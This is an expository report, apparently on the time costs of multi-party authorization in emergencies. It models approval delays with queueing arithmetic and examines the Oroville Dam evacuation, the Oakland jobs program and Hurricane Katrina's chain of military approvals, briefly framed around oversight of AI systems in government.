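# Speed costs of multi-party authorization in disaster, cyber and security crises

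## What multi-party authorization is and where the time goes

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people or offices to approve an action before anyone may take it. Common examples in government are payments that need a co-signature, operations that need another agency's consent, and field officers' plans that need a superior's sign-off. Such rules guard against error and abuse, but the time they take can do harm in a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack. AI systems now do part of the work of government, which raises the question of how much harm the wait would do in an emergency if several officials had to approve what a government's AI does. Nearly all the evidence comes from crises in which people did the work.

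AI-mediated government action means government action in which an AI system prepares, decides or carries out a substantial part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes AI agents in government departments that act too fast and too often for any official to review each act. It proposes recording in advance which acts an agent may take and sending the rest to one named officer for approval before the agent acts. The argument for requiring several approvers starts from a worry about concentrated power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that centralized government AI systems lend themselves to authoritarian use because they face fewer internal and legal checks. How much delay an extra approval adds depends on the system's role. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recommending an action from executing it, and notes that letting a system execute actions directly can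 speed up the consequences and remove a chance to review the action first.

### Authorization and its forms

The most exact vocabulary comes from computer security. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure systems, defines authorization as evaluating whether a request from a specific, already identified party should go ahead. In government the word usually means the result of that evaluation, the permission that an official, unit or system must have to act.

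At Google, multi-party authorization means that an engineer's request for a risky action waits until a second person approves it. This catches honest mistakes and stops a lone insider or an attacker who has taken over one workstation, but not an attacker who has taken over many. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *dual authorization* in its glossary as requiring at least two authorized people, each capable of spotting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. By that standard, a second signature from someone who cannot judge the request only adds delay. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, and that the system has little value if nobody can say no.

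One version of the dual authorization control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, says organizations should weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Another version, in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, says organizations do not require two approvals in those cases. Outside emergencies, the delay can be partly intentional. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) reports that Google added multi-party approval to its office software partly to slow down far-reaching changes, such as switching off multi-factor authentication.

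In government, the approvers often work in different institutions. In *Sustainable solutions to barriers of point-of-care diagnostic testing services*, focus-group participants in Ghana described imported test kits that sat at the port while the waiver papers went from a procurement director to a minister and then to parliament. One participant said this could take more than six months. Each office that must approve a request before it moves on is an approval layer. In serial approval, the layers decide one after another, so their times add up. In parallel approval, everyone gets the request at once, so the total time depends on the slowest approver whose consent is required. Threshold approval needs only some of the eligible people, for example any two of five.

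An escalation chain is the sequence of people a report or request must pass through before it reaches someone with the authority to decide. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, describe Liberia's chain for disease outbreaks, which runs from health facility to district to county to the national level. When one level is overwhelmed, it asks the next level up for help.

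Two methods avoid the need to seek approval during a crisis. Pre-authorization gives permission in advance for a defined kind of action under defined conditions. After-the-fact review lets someone act at once and requires others to approve or examine the action later. Google uses this kind of review with its "breakglass" mechanism, which bypasses the authorization system in an emergency. Only a few people are allowed to use it, the company monitors every use, and a team might review the past week's uses at its regular meeting.

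### The stages of a response

A crisis response passes through eight stages, and only some of them are due to the approval rule. In a hypothetical case, contaminated water enters a city's mains at 2:00 in the morning, and the water utility's duty manager and the public health officer must both agree before a crew shuts a main.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Authorization delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
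| Noticing the problem | The night operator takes the alarm for a faulty sensor | 40 | No |
| Framing a request | The operator works out which main to shut and writes it down | 10 | No |
| Finding the approver | The manager answers at once; the health officer's listed number is out of date | 15 | Yes |
| Waiting in the queue | The health officer is on another call | 10 | Yes |
| Deliberation | Both read the request | 5 | Yes |
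| Disagreement | The manager wants the whole main shut; the officer wants to spare the hospital's branch | 15 | Yes |
| Relaying the decision | The control room passes the approval to the crews | 5 | Yes |
| Mobilization | The crews have no valve key and fetch one (30); then both drive to the same valve while a second stays open (20) | 50 | No |

Authorization delay is the time between a request being ready and permission reaching those who will act. Mobilization time is the time they then need to carry out the action. Getting the two signatures took 50 of the 150 minutes before the main closed. Another 40 minutes were lost because people didn't know the facts, 30 because a tool was missing, and 20 because people who already had permission coordinated poorly.

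Two questions help to tell these apart in real cases. The first is whether the people on the spot could lawfully have gone ahead without the other office's approval. If so, the problem between them was coordination. The second is whether anything would have happened sooner if permission had come an hour earlier. If not, the delay came from supplies, plans or knowledge.

The start of authorization delay is less clear, because rules about what a request must contain lengthen the framing stage, which the definition excludes. Case-area targeted interventions, which contain cholera by treating the households around each patient, are an example. *Optimizing the implementation of case-area targeted interventions during cholera outbreaks* reports that teams in Nepal had to wait for a laboratory culture to confirm each case, and that the intervention came an average of 3.9 days after the patient's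 admission. Although a required test is not an approver, it kept the teams from starting just as a required signature would.

### Two kinds of record

Few records of real emergencies separate the stages this finely. One of the better ones comes from the Oroville Dam in California, where erosion below the emergency spillway led three counties to evacuate on February 12, 2017. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, interviewed the sheriffs and estimated how long each county took to decide after learning of the danger, and then to send its first public warning. Butte County, next to the dam, took 20 minutes to decide and another 31 to send the warning. Yuba County took 45 and 48 minutes, and Sutter County took 50 and 13.

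More than half of Butte's 51 minutes came after the decision, so that time was not authorization delay. Nobody had written a warning message in advance, which added 15 to 20 minutes by the study's estimate. In Yuba, the alert system malfunctioned.

When the clock starts matters just as much. For Butte it starts at about 3:30 p.m., when the sheriff heard what the engineers feared. Geologists had begun to worry at about 2:00, and in between, people on top of the dam discussed when to call it an emergency and who had the power to do so. Some of that hour and a half was spent noticing the danger and some finding the approver, but the two can't now be separated. Luck shortened the delay, because the sheriff had stopped by to thank the staff and was standing behind the incident commander when the commander asked whether the sheriff knew.

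Official advice on dam emergencies reflects the same mixture of causes. FERC (2020), guidance from the US regulator of hydropower dams, groups its suggestions under detection, verification and notification time. For the first two, it mostly recommends equipment such as alarms, cameras and lights on gauges. Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, focus on the approvers. Their checklist for quicker decisions includes naming a stand-in for an absent official, giving those who issue warnings clear legal authority, and involving as few people as possible in the decision. They also recommend triggers that dam operators and local officials agree on beforehand, which come close to pre-authorization.

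Public health records cover many events but give little detail on each. Several countries now track outbreaks against the "7-1-7" target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. Their staff also record the causes of delays. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) sorted 129 such causes from 41 outbreaks in five countries into 26 categories, none of which was approval. Health workers not suspecting the disease accounted for 12 of the causes, a lack of resources to start a response for 10, and poor coordination among agencies for 6.

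Jetoh and colleagues counted 542 causes of delay across 134 events in Liberia between January 2024 and June 2025. None were recorded as "delayed approvals", although Liberia's list of possible causes includes that category. Lack of money or other resources came up 135 times, and logistics problems, including broken motorbikes and fuel shortages, came up 124 times. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* counted 231 cases of patients who sought care late and 186 coordination problems. It counted 19 problems under the whole theme of resources and procurement, which is the theme that includes approvals in Liberia's list.

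These counts are good evidence that approvals are not the usual reason for a slow outbreak response, but weaker evidence that approvals take little time. In Liberia, one confirmed case of mpox or Lassa fever is enough for the county team to start work, so for common outbreaks the permission already exists. A count of zero approval delays under that arrangement may be a result of pre-authorization. The categories can also hide a wait for approval. "No money available" might mean that the account was empty, or that nobody had yet released the money in it. Bochner and colleagues report that when Nigeria set up a flexible fund for outbreak investigations, the median response time fell from 6 days to 2, but that figure alone does not show whether the fund supplied cash or removed an approval. Officials also assess themselves in these reviews, and a district officer may hesitate to write down that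 a superior was slow.

Delays often have several causes at once. In the cholera study, respondents blamed late responses in Mozambique on political difficulty in declaring an outbreak, funding or contract problems that delayed work by one to two months, and a set-up period of at least two weeks. Only the first two could involve waiting for authorization, and the study does not break down the delay by cause.

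### Speed cost and the missing comparison

Minutes of delay are not yet harm. Speed cost is the harm that authorization delay does, compared with what would have happened under a single approver. Write H(t) for the harm if permission arrives t minutes after the request is ready. In the water example permission took 50 minutes. Suppose the duty manager alone would have needed 10, five to read the request and five to pass on the answer. The speed cost is then

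H(50) − H(10),

the extra illness from 40 more minutes of contaminated water. The comparison is with one approver and not with none, because a single official also has to read, think and pick up the phone.

A long delay can have no speed cost. If the only valve key had been in a depot that opened at 4:00, a crew with permission at 3:00 and a crew with permission at 3:40 would both have had to wait until 4:00 to get it. A short delay can also have a very large speed cost, if the contamination reaches the hospital in minute 45.

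Nobody observes H(10), because each emergency happens once, under whatever rule was in force. The obvious substitute is to compare places with different rules. At Oroville, Butte had a single decision maker and took 20 minutes, while in Sutter the sheriff, the fire chief and the county administrator decided together and took 50. The half-hour difference can't all be attributed to the two extra approvers, because Sutter lay downstream and had more time before any water arrived, and Butte's sheriff was in the room with the engineers. Sorensen and Mileti say that with three cases it is impossible to estimate what any one factor contributed. They also think Butte would have been slower if someone had had to call the sheriff at home, which suggests that a single approver's location can matter as much as the number of approvers.

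The speed cost also depends on how the harm is measured. At the meeting in Butte, the engineers agreed that they had roughly an hour before the spillway might fail. It held, so nobody drowned because of the minutes the three counties spent deciding, but if the engineers had been right, the same delay could have led to many deaths. The speed cost is therefore zero if calculated from the actual outcome, but high if calculated from the risk as people saw it that afternoon. The second figure is a better guide to whether a rule is good, though it relies on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

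Authorization rules also change what people do before they ask for approval. An operator who knows that two officials must agree may call them early, on a suspicion, or may wait until the evidence is beyond dispute. Waiting causes a delay that appears in the record as slow detection. Inquiries add another bias because they mostly follow disasters and seldom examine slow approvals that hurt no one or refusals that prevented a mistake. Speed cost as defined does not include the benefit of preventing mistakes, so it still has to be weighed against whatever the second approver prevents.

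A good record can at least show the most time a single approver could have saved, which is the length of the authorization delay. In the water example, changing the number of signatures could not have brought permission forward by more than 50 minutes. The other hundred minutes that angered the city were not part of the authorization delay.

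## How the number and arrangement of approvers changes the wait

Two rules that both require two signatures can produce very different waits. The wait depends largely on how many people are eligible to sign, whether they get the request at the same time or in turn, and how much other work they have.

### Series, parallel and pools

Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ be the reply times of n approvers, each running from the moment the request reaches that person to the moment the answer comes back. Suppose for now that everyone says yes, and let W be the total wait. In serial approval,

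W = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

In parallel approval, if everyone must agree,

W = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

For threshold approval by any k of the n people, sort the reply times from shortest to longest and write T₍ₖ₎ for the k-th in the list (statisticians call these sorted values order statistics). Then

W = T₍ₖ₎.

Getting numbers out of this takes an assumption about how reply times vary. The simplest is the exponential distribution, under which someone who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next minute however long the request has been waiting. Most replies are then fairly quick and a few are slow. If the average reply time is m and people reply independently of each other, the average wait for k of n approvals is

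m × (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)).

While all n people still have the request, the first answer comes n times as fast as one person's would, after m/n on average. That leaves n−1 people, so the next answer takes another m/(n−1), and so on until there are k answers. With an average reply time of one hour:

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after three hours |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 1 hour | 5% |
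| Three in series | 3 hours | 42% |
| All three in parallel | 1.83 hours | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.83 hours | 0.7% |
| Any two of five | 0.45 hours | 0.003% |

Two approvals from a pool can be faster than one from a named person. A named official may be asleep or on another call, and no one else can approve in their place. With a pool, any two members can approve, so the decision doesn't have to wait for the slower ones.

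How much requiring two approvers changes the wait therefore depends on the single-approver rule used for comparison. Approval by any two of five officials is 33 minutes faster on average than approval by one named official. It is 15 minutes slower than approval by any one of the same five, which takes 12 minutes on average. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second isolates the effect of requiring another person.

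The pool's advantage comes entirely from variation in reply times. If every approver took exactly an hour, getting approval from any two of five would also take an hour. More realistically, each approver would need a fixed 20 minutes to read the request, plus an exponentially distributed time averaging 40 minutes. Approval from any two of five would then take 38 minutes on average, which is still faster than the named official, but by a smaller margin than if the whole hour varied.

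Who gives approval can affect the wait as much as how many approvers there are. Streetsblog's *Are Environmental Reviews to Blame for Infrastructure Project Delays* (2011) reports that California saved 10 to 17 months of project time by doing environmental oversight itself instead of leaving it to federal officials. In exchange, the state took on legal liability.

### The queue at a busy approver

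A reply time is partly a fact about the approver's other work. Let μ be the number of requests an approver can handle in a day of uninterrupted work, and λ the average number that arrive each day. If requests arrive at random and the time each one needs varies exponentially, the average time from arrival to answer, in days, is

1/(μ − λ).

In the standard formula for the simplest kind of queue, a desk with a capacity of 12 requests a day takes a twelfth of a day on average to handle a request that arrives when the desk is empty. With 10 arrivals a day, the average rises to half a day, most of it spent behind other requests. With 11.5 arrivals it is two days, so 15% more requests make the wait four times as long. Above 12 the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts.

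Crises usually bring a surge of requests, and the backlog lasts after the surge ends. If an approver who can handle 12 requests a day receives 18 a day for five days and 10 a day after that, the surge leaves about 30 unanswered. The approver can then clear only two a day from the backlog, so catching up takes another 15 days. A rule at FEMA, the US disaster agency, created an actual backlog by sending spending above $100,000 to one official. A surge may also reduce capacity if the same person who approves requests must brief the governor.

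Queues also weaken the case for asking everyone at once. Suppose five approvers can each review 12 requests a day, and 10 requests arrive daily, each needing two approvals. If the office assigns each request to two of the five, every approver gets four a day and answers in 0.125 days on average, and the slower of the two takes about 0.19 days. If the office sends every request to all five, each approver gets ten a day and takes 0.5 days on average. The second-fastest reply then comes after about 0.23 days, treating the replies as independent. The answer is slower because three of the five reviews are wasted work. The office can avoid this by withdrawing the request from the others as soon as two have agreed, though that saves nothing if they have already read it.

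### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The best-known calculation about multiple approvals comes from a jobs program, not an emergency. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency planned to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal that would create permanent jobs for minority workers. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that money was available, local people seemed to be in favor and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

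Pressman and Wildavsky blamed everyday causes, including the many approvals the project needed and the work of maintaining agreements. They counted 30 decision points, where the project needed an agreement before it could continue, and 70 clearances, the individual consents those agreements required.

If each clearance has a chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all N succeed is pᴺ. With p at 95%, the chance of unanimous agreement falls below one half at the 14th clearance. After 70 it is

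0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or less than 3%. Nobody in this calculation is hostile. Each participant is very likely to say yes, and the project almost certainly hits a no somewhere.

Their estimate of the total delay was about four and a half years, or a little over three weeks per clearance. That figure depends on assumed durations, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it. *Local Implementation of Public Policy* (Boulay, 1981) identifies three elements in their model of delay: how strongly decision-makers feel, what resources they have, and how negative their attitudes are toward the program. Separating these elements is useful because delays with different causes need different remedies. More staff would help an overworked supporter but would do little about an opponent who is in no hurry.

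The 3% figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of agreement at each clearance. If that chance is 99% instead of 95%, the chance of getting all 70 clearances rises to 49%. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model's sensitivity and concluded that its "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations. Alexander also found no empirical basis for the probabilities and thought the model fitted only one special case of how programs are carried out. O'Toole similarly complains that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

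Elinor Bowen had already attacked the independence assumption in 1982, and with it the idea that one refusal ends the matter. In her account, officials can persist, package several clearances together, build a bandwagon so that early agreement encourages later agreement, or shrink the policy until it needs less consent. Some invented numbers show how much these tactics could change the result:

- If every refused request gets one more try, with the same 95% chance, the chance of success at each clearance becomes 99.75%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 84%.
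- If officials can package the 70 clearances into ten deals, each with a 95% chance, the chance of getting them all is 60%.
- If the first yes has a 95% chance and each later one a 99.9% chance once the earlier participants have agreed, the overall chance is 89%.

Bowen's reply is convincing about whether a program eventually goes ahead, but each refusal still adds a delay when officials persist. If they repeat each request until it is approved, and each attempt has a 95% chance of approval, 70 clearances take about 74 attempts on average. Most of the wait comes from the 70 attempts that the rule would require even without refusals. Unlike persistence, packaging clearances or adopting a smaller policy would reduce that number.

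Emergency decisions seldom need close to 70 clearances. If three approvers each have a 95% chance of agreeing, all three agree at the first attempt 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, the delay depends on how long the disagreement lasts, which the Oakland model doesn't estimate.

### From waiting to harm

The same extra wait can be trivial or disastrous, depending on how harm builds up. The table uses hypothetical figures to compare a single approver, who answers after one day, with three approvers in series, who answer after three. The last column adds two more days to show whether further delay does more damage or less.

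| Shape of harm | Example | Extra harm from waiting 3 days, not 1 | Extra harm from waiting 5 days, not 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | Bad water makes 10 people ill each day | 20 people | 20 people |
| Closing rescue window | 100 people are trapped, and the number still alive halves each day | 38 people | 9 people |
| Exponential growth | An outbreak of 100 cases doubles every two days | 141 cases | 283 cases |
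| Fixed deadline | A dam fails on day 2 with 100 people below it | 100 people | 0 people |

When delay causes harm at a steady rate, the total harm is the harm per day times the extra days, so the average wait is enough to estimate it. If the daily harm is small, a government can tolerate several approvers and even a slow argument between them.

When time to rescue people is running out, approval delays do most of their harm at the start. Saving an hour on the first request to send a search team matters far more than saving an hour on the fifth day, when few people are left to save. An official who looks only at the later requests could reasonably conclude that approvals do little harm, but would underestimate the harm to the response as a whole.

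When a crisis grows exponentially, each day of delay does more damage than the last, so an unpredictable wait is worse than a steady one with the same average. An outbreak that doubles every two days grows fourfold during a four-day wait. If the wait is equally likely to be zero or eight days, the average is still four, but the outbreak grows by a factor of 8.5 on average, because half the time it grows sixteenfold. An approver who is usually prompt but sometimes unreachable is therefore a bad choice for an epidemic, whatever their average reply time.

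A fixed deadline makes the average nearly irrelevant. If missing it causes a loss L, the expected speed cost is

L × (chance that the several approvers miss it − chance that a single approver misses it).

The last column of the first table gives these chances for a deadline three hours away. Replacing one named approver with three in series raises the chance of missing the deadline from 5% to 42%, which increases the expected loss by 37% of L. Requiring any two of five approvers would make missing it very unlikely. The engineers at Oroville thought they faced a deadline of this kind.

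### When approvers fail together

The 0.003% chance of missing the deadline when any two of five approvers can authorize is implausibly low, because it assumes that their delays are independent. In a crisis, one problem can delay all five. The phone network may go down, they may all be in the same meeting, or they may all want to see the same missing engineering report before they sign.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared failure puts every approver out of reach for ten hours. That adds an hour to the average wait under every rule that asks people at the same time. The average rises from 0.45 to 1.45 hours for a pool in which any two of five can approve, and from 1 to 2 hours for one named approver. The chance of missing the three-hour deadline rises to about 10% for the pool and 14% for the named approver. The pool still does better, but it loses nearly all of its apparent reliability.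 Adding more members on the same phone network won't restore that reliability, though adding an approver in another city might.

Shared delays affect each rule differently. In the extreme case, all the approvers take exactly the same time, perhaps because they are all waiting for that one report. If the average is still one hour, the average wait for any two of five rises from 0.45 hours to 1. The average wait for all three in parallel falls from 1.83 hours to 1, because nobody is slower than the rest. The average for three in series stays at three hours if each reply still takes as long as before, though in practice the second and third approvers might answer immediately when the report arrives.

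The exponential assumption can also understate how long the slowest replies take. Streetsblog reported that Representative Peter DeFazio complained about a project that faced a four-to-six-week wait because one official was on vacation. This is a politician's anecdote about construction, but delays of this kind are familiar in offices.

Suppose an approver answers in half an hour 95% of the time and otherwise takes ten and a half hours. The average is still one hour. If three such people are asked in parallel and all must agree, there is a 14% chance that at least one is slow, and the average wait is 1.9 hours. If any two of the three are enough, the average wait is 34 minutes, because a long delay requires two of them to be slow on the same occasion. If 70 approvers must all agree, the chance that none is slow is 3%, the same figure as in the Oakland calculation, even if every one of them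 is certain to say yes.

Under the exponential assumption, an hour without an answer doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to be. With the approver who is usually quick, however, any silence beyond half an hour means another ten hours of waiting. It would then be sensible to ask someone else at once, but a rule that names only one official forbids this.

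## Requests that climb a chain of command: Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on the US Gulf Coast on the morning of Monday, August 29, 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and thousands of people waited for rescue on roofs, on highway overpasses and at the Superdome, the city's football stadium. The armed forces had helicopters, boats and trucks that could reach them. Requests for that help had to go from local government to the state, then to FEMA, then to the Pentagon, and many people afterwards blamed this process for the slow rescue. Evidence from two congressional inquiries and an audit supports the complaint fairly well for the first day and a half, but much less after that.

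### The approval layers

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Approval Process, Tracking, and Financial Management of DoD Disaster Relief Efforts* (2008) calls the department a "fifth-level responder". The department normally acts only after local government, the state, FEMA and whichever other federal agency leads on the problem.

*A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee, lists the layers that a state's request for military help passes through. The state asks FEMA's coordinating officer at the disaster, who asks a military counterpart, the defense coordinating officer. That officer passes the request to the military task force for the disaster. The task force sends it through Northern Command, the headquarters for military operations in North America, to the office of the Secretary of Defense, and then it goes to the Joint Staff's directorate of military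 support. At each layer, someone checks that the military can do what the state wants and that the law allows it. An approved request then goes back down to a unit.

According to *Military Operations*, the chapter on the armed forces in the Senate committee's report on Katrina, the directorate judged each request by six criteria:

- legality, meaning whether the mission complies with the law;
- lethality, or the chance that troops will use deadly force or face it;
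- risk to the safety of the troops;
- cost, including who pays;
- appropriateness, or whether the mission is in the department's interest;
- readiness, or the effect on the department's ability to do its main job.

The directorate made a recommendation to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a civilian office checked the request against department policy, and the Secretary decided. The White House later counted 21 steps and called the process "overly bureaucratic". General Richard Myers, the chairman at the time, answered that if there were 21 steps, they took 21 seconds, but neither figure measures how long anyone waited.

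Some of the layers existed for good reasons. Only the President and the Secretary of Defense can order federal forces to deploy, so the Defense Department treats what FEMA calls a "mission assignment" as a request. Federal troops generally may not do police work, so someone has to check whether a request is legal. The requests could also be poor. At a February 2006 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2007), Senator Susan Collins said that FEMA officials complained of long reviews, while defense officials complained that FEMA's requests were too vague to act on.

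Appropriateness was the weakest of the six criteria. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the governing directive did not clearly define it, so staff had no policy for checking whether someone else could do the job. With a test this vague, reviewers can always ask another question, and requesters can't prepare the answer in advance.

### How long the requests took

The inquiries give enough dates to reconstruct the wait for five requests or groups of requests.

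| Request | Asked | Permission | What the wait held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two helicopters for damage surveys | Sunday, Aug. 28, 5 p.m. | Monday, 7 p.m. | Up to a day of surveys |
| Aircraft for eight water-rescue teams | By Monday, Aug. 29 | Tuesday, by 11 a.m. | Probably little, because the planes had nowhere to land |
| Flights taking evacuees to Houston | Thursday, Sept. 1, evening | Friday | Nothing, because evacuation flights had begun by 8 a.m. Thursday |
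| Supplies for two states, up to $1 billion | Thursday, Sept. 1, by phone; Friday, 6:15 p.m., formally | Friday, by 7:41 p.m. | Perhaps a day of food flights to Mississippi |
| Seven further requests, $805 million | Drafted Saturday, Sept. 3, to Monday, Sept. 5 | Monday evening | Little, because much of the work was under way |

The Senate committee found the approval itself too slow in only one case, the request for helicopters. FEMA wanted them to carry teams to survey the damage. The directorate issued its order about a day after receiving the request, and an air cavalry brigade in Texas got its orders early on Tuesday. The crews took off within hours and were in Baton Rouge by 1 p.m. *Military Operations* quotes Captain Michael McDaniel, the Navy's liaison to FEMA, on the directorate's habit of sending requests back for rewording when all he wanted was "some helicopter support down there".

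The effective delay that day was shorter than it looks. The storm would have kept the helicopters on the ground for most of Monday, and FEMA had asked for them to start work on Tuesday, which they did. The Coast Guard made its first rescue at about 3 p.m. on Monday in 60-knot winds, so a prompt approval could have put the survey teams in the air perhaps 22 hours sooner, though much of that time was in darkness. Those hours may still have mattered, since the teams' job was to assess the damage. But earlier survey flights would have helped only if their reports had reached the people making decisions. Coast Guard crews were lifting people out of New Orleans on Monday evening, yet Admiral Timothy Keating, the commander of Northern Command, still woke on Tuesday believing that the city had escaped the worst.

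On Tuesday morning Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense, removed most of the layers of approval. He was in charge because the Secretary was traveling with the President. At 7:30 a.m. Central time he told senior officials to anticipate FEMA's requests, then phoned Keating and offered what he later called a "blank check" for any forces Keating thought necessary. At 3:40 p.m. Myers told the heads of the services to act on the spoken order and complete the paperwork later.

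Under the military's immediate response authority, a local commander may act without higher approval when lives or property are in immediate danger and there is no time to ask. The department's directives still require a spoken request from a civilian official, and the commander's service will probably have to pay. The authority normally covers only the area near the commander's base. Another order, at 10 p.m. on Tuesday, let commanders use it anywhere in the disaster region as long as they coordinated with the new task force.

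As at Oroville, the length of the wait for the billion-dollar request depends on which event is counted as its start. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, talked with a colleague late Tuesday or early Wednesday about having the military take on supplies, but the Senate committee found no evidence that FEMA told the Pentagon before Thursday. That day Ken Burris, FEMA's acting director of operations, phoned Colonel Richard Chavez at the Pentagon and asked the department to take over logistics in Louisiana and Mississippi. Chavez replied that this would need a call from one cabinet secretary to the other and a good deal of legal advice. Burris toned down the wording, and defense officials asked what "full logistics support" meant. FEMA had the formal request ready at 6:15 p.m. Friday, and *A Failure of Initiative* quotes an email sent at 7:41 p.m. reporting that the Secretary had agreed.

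The authorization delay was at most 86 minutes from the formal request, which is fast for a decision of that size, but more than a day from the phone call. Much of the extra time was spent framing the request, but the approval rule also accounts for some of it, since Chavez's answer was about who had to approve the request.

Of the five waits, this one is the most likely to have hurt people. Food was running short in Mississippi, and a senior planner at Northern Command said that before Friday the command had no real authority even to collect the details. Once the command had that authority, its planners discovered that trucks meant for Mississippi had gone to Louisiana. They arranged flights carrying about 10,000 cases of meals on Saturday and 40,000 on Sunday. If permission had come on Thursday, those flights might have started a day earlier. Even after the Secretary agreed, smaller rules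 hindered the effort. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplied the meals, apparently refused to load them onto transport provided by FEMA because it used only carriers approved by the department. It offered to arrange its own transport within 24 to 48 hours.

By the weekend, approval was close to a formality. Officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent agency, drafted the seven further requests together. Paul McHale, the assistant secretary for homeland defense, said the Pentagon wrote requests and sent them to FEMA, which copied them and sent them back for action.

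### The governor and the White House

The best-known delay was over ground troops. On Monday, the day of landfall, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, asked President Bush for "everything you've got", and she later asked for 40,000 soldiers. The state and federal governments then argued over who would command the National Guard, the part-time soldiers who normally answer to a state's governor. The President ordered 7,200 active-duty troops to the region at about 11 a.m. on Saturday, five days after landfall.

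Bush discussed control of the National Guard with Blanco in private aboard Air Force One late on Friday morning. She refused to hand it over but said she would let him know within 24 hours if she changed her mind. At 11:32 p.m. the White House faxed a compromise under which one federal officer would command the Guard under Blanco and the federal troops under Bush, with the federal side prevailing in a conflict. Blanco rejected it at 8:56 a.m. on Saturday, and Bush announced the federal deployment two hours later.

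The timing suggests that the troops were waiting for an answer, and New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin, said publicly that people died because of the delay. The White House and the governor's office deny that the dispute delayed the deployment. But Myers told the Senate committee that the chain of command had to be settled before a large force could go, which suggests that it did. The White House did not let the committee interview its staff, and *Military Operations* does not establish why the President waited.

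If the dispute held up the troops, it probably delayed them by about a day, from Friday's meeting to Saturday's announcement. Any such delay was not strictly an authorization delay, because Governor Blanco had been asking for federal troops all week and the President needed no further consent from her. On Saturday he sent them without getting command of the Guard. The two sides were negotiating over coordination, but the negotiation may have delayed the troops as a missing authorization would have.

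It is also unclear how much harm a day's wait for these troops did. General Russel Honoré, who commanded the federal forces on the coast, told Northern Command on Thursday to "push back" on the governor's request, because enough Guard soldiers were arriving. Honoré wanted helicopters and buses for the rescue and evacuation. The number of Guard members in Louisiana rose from about 6,000 on Tuesday to more than 17,000 on Saturday. A Marine general said that the President's order changed the Marines' own plans only by adding a unit from the West Coast.

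Guard soldiers under a governor can make arrests, and Blanco refused because she feared they would lose that power under federal command. General Steven Blum, who headed the National Guard Bureau in Washington, gave her the same advice. McHale, who had recommended the single commander, later told Congress it was a good thing that nobody had put an officer in the crossfire between a president and a governor.

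### Delays with other causes

Most of the time lost in the first days had little to do with waiting for approval. New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only 19 hours before landfall, although forecasters had warned of the danger 56 hours ahead. After landfall, hardly anyone in Washington knew what had happened. McHale's office received a report at 5 p.m. on Monday that two levees had failed, but the Army Corps of Engineers could not confirm it overnight. Confirmation of one breach reached the Pentagon at 1:47 p.m. on Tuesday, and some senior defense officials did not learn the cause of the flooding until Wednesday.

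Distance accounted for more of the delay. Three Navy ships left Virginia on Wednesday and were due off Louisiana on Sunday. A hospital ship finished loading staff and equipment in Baltimore on Friday and reached Mississippi a week later. The ships needed this time to mobilize, and earlier approval would have brought them sooner only if someone had known to request them earlier. The Senate committee traced the late arrival of the water-rescue teams from California to flooded airports in New Orleans and Gulfport, although witnesses blamed the Pentagon's approval process.

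On Tuesday morning Myers asked how many requests the Joint Staff had received from FEMA and was told there were none. The answer evidently didn't count the helicopters that the directorate had dealt with the evening before. An approver can't delay a request that nobody has made, and defense officials have relied on this point ever since.

The approval rule also delayed preparations, which weakens this defense. At 1 p.m. on Sunday, the day before landfall, Honoré asked Northern Command to identify helicopters, boats and radios that could go to the coast. Making this list would not have committed anyone to anything, but twelve hours after landfall the command's director of operations, General Richard Rowe, still did not have one. Rowe said he was "somewhat hamstrung" by the directorate's wish to wait for FEMA's requests.

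According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the Pentagon says it honored every official request, but FEMA staff say that officers turned missions down in informal talks beforehand and that FEMA then did not formally request them. The House committee did not resolve the dispute. If FEMA's account is right, those refusals were never recorded, and the surviving record of fast approvals covers only requests that were likely to succeed.

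### Acting before the request, and the price

Other forces acted without waiting for requests to climb the chain of command. Coast Guard helicopter crews worked without specific orders in the first days because they saw people to rescue wherever they looked, and by September 20 the service had organized the rescue or evacuation of 33,544 people. Louisiana's National Guard, which needed only the governor's approval, was at work within hours after the storm passed. Even in the regular forces, the overwhelming majority of deployments began before FEMA or its parent department asked for them.

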